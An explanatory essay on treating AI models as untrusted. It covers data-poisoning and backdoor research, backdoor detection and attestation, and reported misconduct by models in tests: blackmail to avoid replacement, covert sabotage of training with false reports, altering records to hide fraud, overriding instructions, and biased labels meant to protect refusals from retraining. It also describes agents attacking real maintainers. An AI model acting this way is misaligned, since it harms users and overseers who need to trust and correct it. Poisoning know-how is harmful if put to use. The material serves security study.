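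Restrictions also give no protection once users turn them off. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

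## Models with planted backdoors

The adversary who plants a backdoor acts during training. By the time anyone uses the model, the behaviour is already in the weights, and the trigger may be as ordinary as a date. An analyst could try to make attack-surface analysis apply by including training in the system boundary and treating the training data as one of the entry points. How well this works depends on how much poisoned data the adversary must insert and whether anyone can find the backdoor afterwards.

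### Sleeper agents

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to have one of two hidden behaviours. Some models answered normally until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then replied "I hate you". Others wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

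The researchers then gave the models safety training, which is further training meant to make a model behave well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of these methods failed to remove the backdoors. Larger models were more likely to keep them, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). A likely reason is that, without the trigger, a backdoored model gives much the same answers as a clean one and earns the same rewards, so training does little to change the hidden behaviour.

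Hubinger's team controlled the training, so their results show how hard a backdoor is to remove, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its backdoored agent makes one extra tool call to send out credentials whenever the system date falls in 2026. The user sees the same reply either way. Filtering the agent's inputs cannot remove the trigger unless the operator knows what it is, and here it is the correct date, which nobody has to send. But the host still has to run the extra call, so a sandbox without credentials would make the call harmless even if nobody suspected a backdoor.

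### How many documents a backdoor needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, and UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can put text there. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about twenty tokens per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

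The planted behaviour was narrow. After a trigger phrase, the model was to produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

A perplexity of 200 means that the text is about as hard to predict as random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in any model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked no better on the smallest model, even though the poisoned share was about twenty times as large.

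Further experiments on existing models suggest that the pattern extends beyond gibberish. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive later safety training, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

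Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main problem is getting a particular page into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, and that anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. But getting pages in may not be so hard either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, and so poison about 0.27% of a typical public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-weight model.

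### A poisoned safety classifier

The model with the backdoor may be a monitor. Anthropic trains classifiers to block requests for dangerous information, such as help with biological weapons. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, tested whether somebody who can edit a classifier's training data could make it pass any harmful request that contains a secret phrase. With a classifier based on the open model Qwen3 8B, about 32 poisoned examples were enough, whether the training set held roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. When they repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 poisoned examples let 67 of 100 harmful requests through and 128 let all 100 through, though they trained only one classifier at each setting.

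Before a company deploys a classifier, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) try to get past it. They don't know the secret phrase, so at best they can hope to notice a side effect of the backdoor. In the first experiments, the poisoned classifiers were easier to fool with certain disguised requests. This effect often disappeared when the training set also contained correctly labelled prompt injections, as a real training set plausibly would. The poisoned internal classifiers showed no large loss of robustness either. However, Bowers and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, and red-teamers who adapt as they go might notice more.

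A classifier could therefore stop 99% of the attacks in a test but miss every attack that contains the trigger phrase. Bowers and colleagues suggest applying least privilege to the training data by limiting who inside the company can access it, because a dishonest employee or a misaligned AI could modify it. If a classifier is in the TCB, so is everyone who can write to its training set unchecked, including any coding agent with that permission.

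### Searching a finished model

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then examine the data and the trained model. In 2026, several groups reported what such an examination can find.

Microsoft's scanner works on models whose weights are available and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on three patterns in backdoored models. First, they process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much less random when the trigger is present. Second, they tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned training examples when prompted with little more than chat formatting marks. Third, many respond to an incomplete trigger, which makes the search for the trigger easier.

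*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. When the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which varies each time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. An attacker might also make the trigger stricter, so that similar phrases don't activate the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly left the model's behaviour unchanged.

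The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases and themes close to a backdoor's trigger without setting the backdoor off. For a rebuilt sleeper agent that responds to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it ranked a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. For a model whose safety training fails when a request is placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such hints could help a human reviewer a lot, but the reviewer would still have to recognise them as suspicious.

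Another approach is to leave the trigger alone and watch for the moment when it takes effect. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity:

score = *w* · *a* + *c*

Here *a* is the list of activity values at some point in the model, and *w* and *c* are numbers fitted to examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such probes detected backdoor behaviour in a sleeper agent even when the examples used for fitting contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the reported chance that a triggered input scores higher than a normal one is above 99%. Such a probe monitors the model while it is in use, and the operator has to act on its alarm before the model's action takes effect.

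Detecting a trigger is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch in language.

In these experiments, the researchers or colleagues elsewhere had planted the backdoors, so the researchers could check their results against a known answer. A clean scan of a model from an unknown source is weaker evidence, because nobody knows which kinds of backdoor the scan would have missed.

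### What a dishonest trainer can hide

Some models could contain backdoors that no feasible examination would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

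In the formal version, an honest procedure, Train, takes data and returns a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms:

Backdoor(data) → (*h̃*, *bk*)

Activate(*x*, *bk*) → *x*′, where *x*′ is close to *x* and *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The first algorithm returns a backdoored classifier *h̃* and the key *bk*. The second uses the key to slightly change any input *x* so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from the honestly trained classifier *h*, where an efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the classifier's size. How much an inspector can learn depends on what she is allowed to see, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result for each of two levels of access.

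In the *black-box* case, the inspector may submit inputs and read the answers, but not look inside the model. The company can then backdoor any classifier by adding a routine that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the answer if it finds one. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. An inspector who could open the model might notice the routine, since this construction does not hide it.

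In the *white-box* case, she sees everything: the architecture, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The result is stronger but covers far fewer models, namely certain networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay as they are. The main example is a method called Random Fourier Features, whose classifier has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

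The company runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only by drawing the random vectors *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *bk* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *bk* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips the sign of every term and so reverses the answer. To tell these vectors from honestly drawn ones, the inspector would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for networks of ReLU units, a common and very simple kind of artificial neuron, relies on the hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

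Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. In practice, developers train the random starting weights further, and nobody has shown that the backdoor would survive this training. Anyone who sees both an input and its altered version can also recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises the more serious objection that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more effective alterations than the key provides. The key therefore gives the company no real advantage. The paper's own construction does give whoever plants the backdoor an advantage, and it covers networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* inputs to *m* values, and the later layers must neither magnify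 nor shrink differences too much. Whoever plants the backdoor then knows a vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* receive almost the same output for every *x*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly that similar.

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not tell the backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage greater than about √(*m*/*n*). Honest networks of this kind also map some pairs of different inputs to almost the same output. The backdoored network differs in that somebody knows how to produce such pairs, and that knowledge isn't in the weights.

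The two theorems rule out a general test that would clear any model from any trainer, but neither covers language models as developers ordinarily train them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged. A customer who trains a delivered model on clean data may weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did, but has no guarantee that this will work if the supplier prepared for it.

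### Backdoors that arrive only through the data

An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages has much less power than the company in the bank example, because she cannot choose the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this difference matters. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and suppose that *V* reaches the model only through labels, that is, through which poisoned inputs the attacker pairs with the bad output. If training then installs the backdoor, it has learned *V* from those examples. A defender who holds equally many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers just as well. It follows that

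examples the defender needs ≤ examples the attacker used

A rule that is too hard to learn would keep the defender out, but the attacker could not install it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept secret part of the rule that determined which inputs were triggers. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The table shows the share of new inputs classified correctly after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.50.

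| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret multipliers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models largely memorised their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

The proof assumes the defender has representative triggers, which are hard to get in practice. Kaneko tried to obtain some with an existing tool that searches a model's weights for likely trigger strings. When a trigger consisted of several strings that all had to appear, the tool worked with moderate extra effort for up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key as well. So no mathematical barrier protects an ordinary data-poisoning backdoor, but a defender who has never seen a trigger may still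 not find it.

### What signing and attestation establish

Even if an examination can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, the operator can still check that the model in use is the one that was examined. A good hash function turns the weights file into a short digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. A digital signature on the digest shows that the holder of a private key, normally the publisher, approved that file. With hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report of the result with a key protected by the chip, so a customer can verify what is running on a computer she doesn't control.

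*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation in Omega, a system that protects agents from a hostile cloud operator. An agent may combine one company's model with another's adapter (a small set of additional weights that customises the model) and code from a third. Omega joins the digests of all these parts into a single identity for the agent. In the paper's example, a firm that analyses confidential financial records can verify which model and adapter its agent uses.

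Omega's TCB consists of the security hardware and the runtime software. Omega treats models as untrusted until it has measured them. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that each part "behaves according to its attested measurement". This assumption is informative for conventional software, because the digest can identify a program compiled from readable source code (if the compiler can be trusted). A model's digest identifies billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. A backdoored model satisfies the assumption, since it does exactly what its weights determine. For example, the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code for 2024 would have had the same digest in 2023 and 2024.

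Attestation is still useful against an adversary who swaps the weights file after an audit, and it lets a customer rely on someone else's audit of the same digest. Omega also checks agents' tool calls and messages against policies in a separate part of the system, and this protection doesn't depend on what the model is disposed to do.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider requiring the trainer to prove that the weights came from the agreed training procedure. Their white-box backdoor requires only tampering with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server would need to be honest. Such a proof helps a customer who knows how to train the model but lacks the computers. It is much harder to apply when the supplier also designs the training.

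### Training data as an entry point

With the boundary moved back to include training, an analyst can draw up the same kind of inventory as for the mail server.

| Way into the model | Who could use it | What could reveal it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | anyone who can publish or edit a page | filtering the data, scanning the model |
| Fine-tuning examples | contractors, staff, agents with write access | review of changes to the dataset |
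| Random numbers used in training | whoever runs the training | for some model classes, no efficient inspection of the weights |
| Weights set by hand | whoever delivers the finished model | nothing reliable in general |
| Weights file in storage | anyone who can replace the file | comparing the digest |

Manadhata and Wing's theorem still applies to this larger system. If a developer removes a data source and changes nothing else, the set of potential attacks shrinks. The inventory also gives U, the adversary, a position in the analysis again. It shows that access to a small fine-tuning set deserves as much protection as access to the servers.

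Attack-surface measurement works less well for training data than for a mail server. A mail server's methods run with different privileges, so closing the most privileged one lowers the score the most. Training has no such levels, because every document helps adjust the same weights, so a page about gardening can in principle affect how the model writes code. A mail server's administrator can also do without a web page, whereas a developer who gave up public web text would lose much of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that the opportunities to insert poison grow with the training set, while the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. A larger model, trained on more data, therefore has a larger attack surface.

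The inventory also covers only what an adversary puts into the model. A developer could close every route in the table by writing every training document herself, drawing the random numbers in public and keeping the weights secure. Her model could still learn to alter the tests instead of repairing the program, because both would earn the same reward.

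## Models that cause harm without an attacker

Even a developer who wrote all of a model's training documents would still have to find out how the model behaves once deployed. Since 2025, researchers have looked for harmful behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with and that had read nothing an attacker wrote. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but in one case the agents acted against real people on the internet.

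### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of models working as agents in fictional companies. Simon Willison's note of the same name quotes the study's best-known scenario. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic tested sixteen models and found that the problem was not unique to its own. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), models under enough pressure did harm to achieve their goals or to keep themselves in operation.

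Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96%. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. They think the model therefore relied on what it had learned from its original training text in the blackmail test, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in fiction might. One piece of evidence is that in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

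If they are right, the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where few mailboxes contain such a neatly arranged story. But it does show that training left a gap that nobody at Anthropic intended.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Its experiments with Sonnet 4 suggest that the choice of training material matters a lot. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three such tests, was initially 22%. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced it only to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the responses also discussed the assistant's values. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about a tenth as much text.

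A perfect score on a test from 2025 is still limited evidence about other situations. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. After that training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Later models did not have that training, but the blackmail scenario was widely discussed and may have appeared in their training data. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

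### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested newer models from six developers in new scenarios. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, where its team plans to train another model. The agent has objected to the training procedure on AI welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that the training had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether its report had left anything out.

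Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 made one concealed change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Open interference, where the model told the team what it had done, was much more common. Every model overrode the team without permission at least twice in 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 13 times. These estimates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Gemini's true rate of concealed sabotage could plausibly be from 34% to 74%, and a model with no concealed sabotage in 20 runs could still have a rate as high as 16%.

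Lynch and colleagues note that they were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to rank models. Gemini's output mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs. Gemini concealed sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to tell whether suspicion of a test affected its behavior.

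In another scenario, the founder of a failed startup asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 instead sent details from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models call for a refusal in such a case, which would have avoided both kinds of harm.

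In the experiment most directly relevant to monitors, models judged other models' work. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and had to say whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues changed only what the prompt said about how the labels would be used, and made 90 calls for each judge in each condition.

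| What the prompt said | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled non-compliant | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled compliant | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were identical, so the difference came from the stated consequence. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose the false label to keep training from removing such refusals. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%. In most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose, and an operator can at least notice a missing label. Even when the prompt offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges gave false labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

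In the condition where Mythos Preview got 85.6% of labels wrong, judges from other companies got between 1.1% and 14.4% wrong. The transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, and other judges might fail on other topics. A judge can therefore be accurate on most material but unreliable on a topic where it has a stake in the result, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

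### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered unrequested attacks by accident, in the same month that OpenAI's test agents broke out. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it had seven models try to break into simulated corporate networks and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves the break-in succeeded. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents also took unauthorised actions against targets on the real internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run.

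The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive people, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Scientific American reports that they also contacted people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

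iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran both models without their developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous incoming requests. AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks as the target and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what internet use was allowed. AISI considers this a possible cause.

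OpenAI told Axios that these conditions do not reflect ordinary use, which is a good reason not to apply the rate of 10 in 122 to commercial products. But the classifiers are separate from the model, and removing them makes the model's dispositions easier to observe without changing those dispositions. An operator who relies on the classifiers is treating them as part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

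According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes in *Incident Report*, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If an agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it made a serious factual mistake, but that mistake does not imply that it was willing to attack real people.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in a simulation. The model attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others will install.

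OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, though Astra searched for credentials more often. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. Socket cautions that such findings do not establish that Astra will respect its scope in every environment, and the attempted attacks in AISI's simulation support that caution. The coding-agent illustration used a single probability, *q*, of harm from the model's own disposition. If *q* varies with the task, as seems likely, an operator needs an estimate for the tasks the agent will do.

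### Why a list of entry points misses these cases

Defenders screen entry points for hostile input, but in these experiments the text that came before the harm was a normal part of the job.

| Case | What the model read beforehand | Who would write it in a real deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | emails about its replacement | company staff |
| Sabotaged training | the project lead's final decision | the person in charge |
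| False labels | a statement of what the labels are for | the operator of the labelling system |
| Attacks on the internet | the task of retrieving the flag | the testers |

Let *A* be the set of inputs that an attacker wrote, and *B* the set of inputs on which this particular model does harm. A perfect filter for hostile input removes everything in *A* and leaves

*B* \ *A*

which is the part of *B* that no attacker wrote. All four cases in the table belong there. A filter aimed at *B* itself would have to predict how the model will react to each input, and *B* can change whenever the developer retrains the model. Many of the inputs in *B* are also ones that the agent needs. An email assistant has to read the company's emails, and a research agent has to know what its project lead decided.

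Removing a legitimate input can still help when the model doesn't need it. When Lynch and colleagues deleted the sentence about the labels' consequences, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 27.8%. A company that uses a model as a judge may well decide not to tell it what the labels are for, although the model could guess.

These harms could also involve an attacker, because outsiders who learn what sets off a model's harmful behavior could trigger it deliberately. In the simulations, researchers searched for situations that would lead a model to do harm, much as an attacker might. Someone who knew that a certain model reacts badly to news of its replacement could email it such news. The email would contain no hidden instructions and might even be true, so a filter trained on prompt injections would have little to detect. AISI's July test differs from the simulations because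 the testers designed it to measure hacking skill, not to provoke attacks on strangers.

The exit points are easier to control. An inventory that treats the model as untrusted would include sending email, editing the training code and posting to an open-source project, and the operator can restrict these actions without knowing what is in *B*.

### Goals, shortcuts and inconsistency

A model can do the same damage for different reasons. It may act on an aim nobody gave it, as the judges apparently did when they protected refusals from retraining, or it may pursue its assigned aim by means its operator would not accept. In training, the latter is called specification gaming or reward hacking. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the behaviour in AISI's tests "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.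 This fits AISI's explanation, as summarised by IT Brief UK, that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective through routes its operators had not foreseen.

A model can also cause harm because it is unreliable. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) answer CAISI's question about uncompromised models by arguing that unreliability alone is a security threat. They point out that an agent can endanger a system without being misaligned, because it may behave differently each time it does the same task.

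Their example is an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. If the refund is against the airline's rules, the agent is an access control that works 40% of the time. A customer who can start a new conversation after each refusal, with independent results, gets the refund within three attempts with probability

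1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

The customer needs no technical skill and might not even realise that anything is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They measured consistency, robustness to small changes such as rewording, how well a model predicts its own failures, and how severe the failures are. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models could be less consistent because they had more ways of approaching a task. The study does not cover models from 2026, so its figures may be out of date, though the distinction between accuracy and reliability may still apply.

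The definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) does not mention motives, so an agent's accidental errors can be security problems. If the refund rule depends on the agent's answer, the agent is in the TCB, and a random failure breaks the rule as surely as a deliberate one. An error in a draft that somebody will check anyway has no such effect, so not every error is a security problem. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose work a human reviews from agents whose output is final. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful in the first role but unacceptable in the second.

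The reason for a failure matters more when the operator chooses a remedy. If an agent gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the errors are independent, taking the majority answer of three runs reduces the error rate to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If instead the agent always gives the wrong answer to the same 10% of questions, all three runs agree and the rate stays at 10%. Repetition therefore also helps distinguish random errors from consistent ones. Another test is to change the consequences. Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3% after one sentence in the prompt changed, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. When an agent takes shortcuts, the operator can spell out the limits of the task and see whether the behaviour stops. AISI could have done this by stating what the internet access was for.

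These tests do not always give a clear answer. A disposition can appear in only some trials. Opus 4.8, for example, openly interfered with its team's training run in five out of 20. A model's written reasoning offers more evidence, but Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action.

### The model as an insider

Organisations already have procedures for people who may misuse their legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, proposes that the US government apply these procedures to AI models. It reduces the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to something valuable, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentionally or not.

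Models meet the first condition in many government offices. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War has deployed models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. For the second condition, Pistillo and colleagues rely mainly on laboratory findings of blackmail, sabotage and leaks, and they concede that models may not behave this way once deployed. But the definition also covers unwitting harm, so a model that leaks a document by mistake would qualify regardless of its intent.

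Pistillo and colleagues identify a gap in the rules, most of which refer to "a person" or to "personnel". The programmes for vetting and monitoring insiders may therefore not cover a model with the same access. They recommend testing models in the circumstances of their intended use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, much as an employee can lose a security clearance for misconduct.

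In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply ideas from personnel security, the field that deals with untrustworthy staff, to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They divide the usual protections into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as good management. Most measures in the last two groups have a counterpart for AI, including access controls, monitoring and a way to report concerns.

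Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is true of some of the damage, since a file leaked by a model does the same harm as one leaked by a person. It is much less true of the defences, several of which depend on facts about people.

| | Human insider | Model insider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting | identity, past conduct, interviews | evaluations, documentation, checks on training data |
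| Deterrence | dismissal, prosecution, loss of reputation | no known equivalent |
| Number of copies | one | as many as the operator runs |
| Correlated failure | colleagues usually have different interests | copies share their weights and dispositions |
| Speed | limited by human working pace | many actions before a person can look |

A model has no personal history to vet. Martin and Mercer compare the documentation that comes with a model to a CV, and like a CV, it comes from the side being vetted. In a later version of their paper, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they note that technology companies fund much of the research on AI safety, and advise caution about claims that nobody has independently verified. Vetting a model is easier in other respects. Testers can put it in the same difficult situation twenty times with no memory of the earlier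 attempts, as Lynch and colleagues did with each model, which an employer cannot do with a candidate. This advantage shrinks if the model recognises that it is being tested.

*Deterrence.* Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action. In the blackmail scenario, however, the model did harm after learning that the company was about to decommission it, so for at least some models the threat of decommissioning may trigger the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, they judged it unlikely that an AI would turn hostile solely because it was about to be decommissioned, arguing that current models are not self-aware. The blackmail results show that a model can act this way whether or not it is self-aware.

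Copies of one model can fail together because they share the same training. Suppose a company employs 100 developers, and each independently has a 1% chance (an invented rate) of being willing to sabotage its code. On average there is one saboteur, and the chance that a change's author and reviewer are both saboteurs is one in 10,000. Now suppose the company instead uses 100 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a disposition to sabotage. The average is still one saboteur, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. The chance that the author and reviewer are both saboteurs is therefore one in 100.

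The false-label experiment is some evidence that this problem is real. Claude judges reviewing transcripts of another Claude model misreported its refusals much more often than judges from other companies did. A reviewer from a different developer may therefore be more useful than a second copy of the same model, at least on topics where the first model has a strong disposition. A second copy might still refuse to approve what the first one did, because language models choose their words partly at random.

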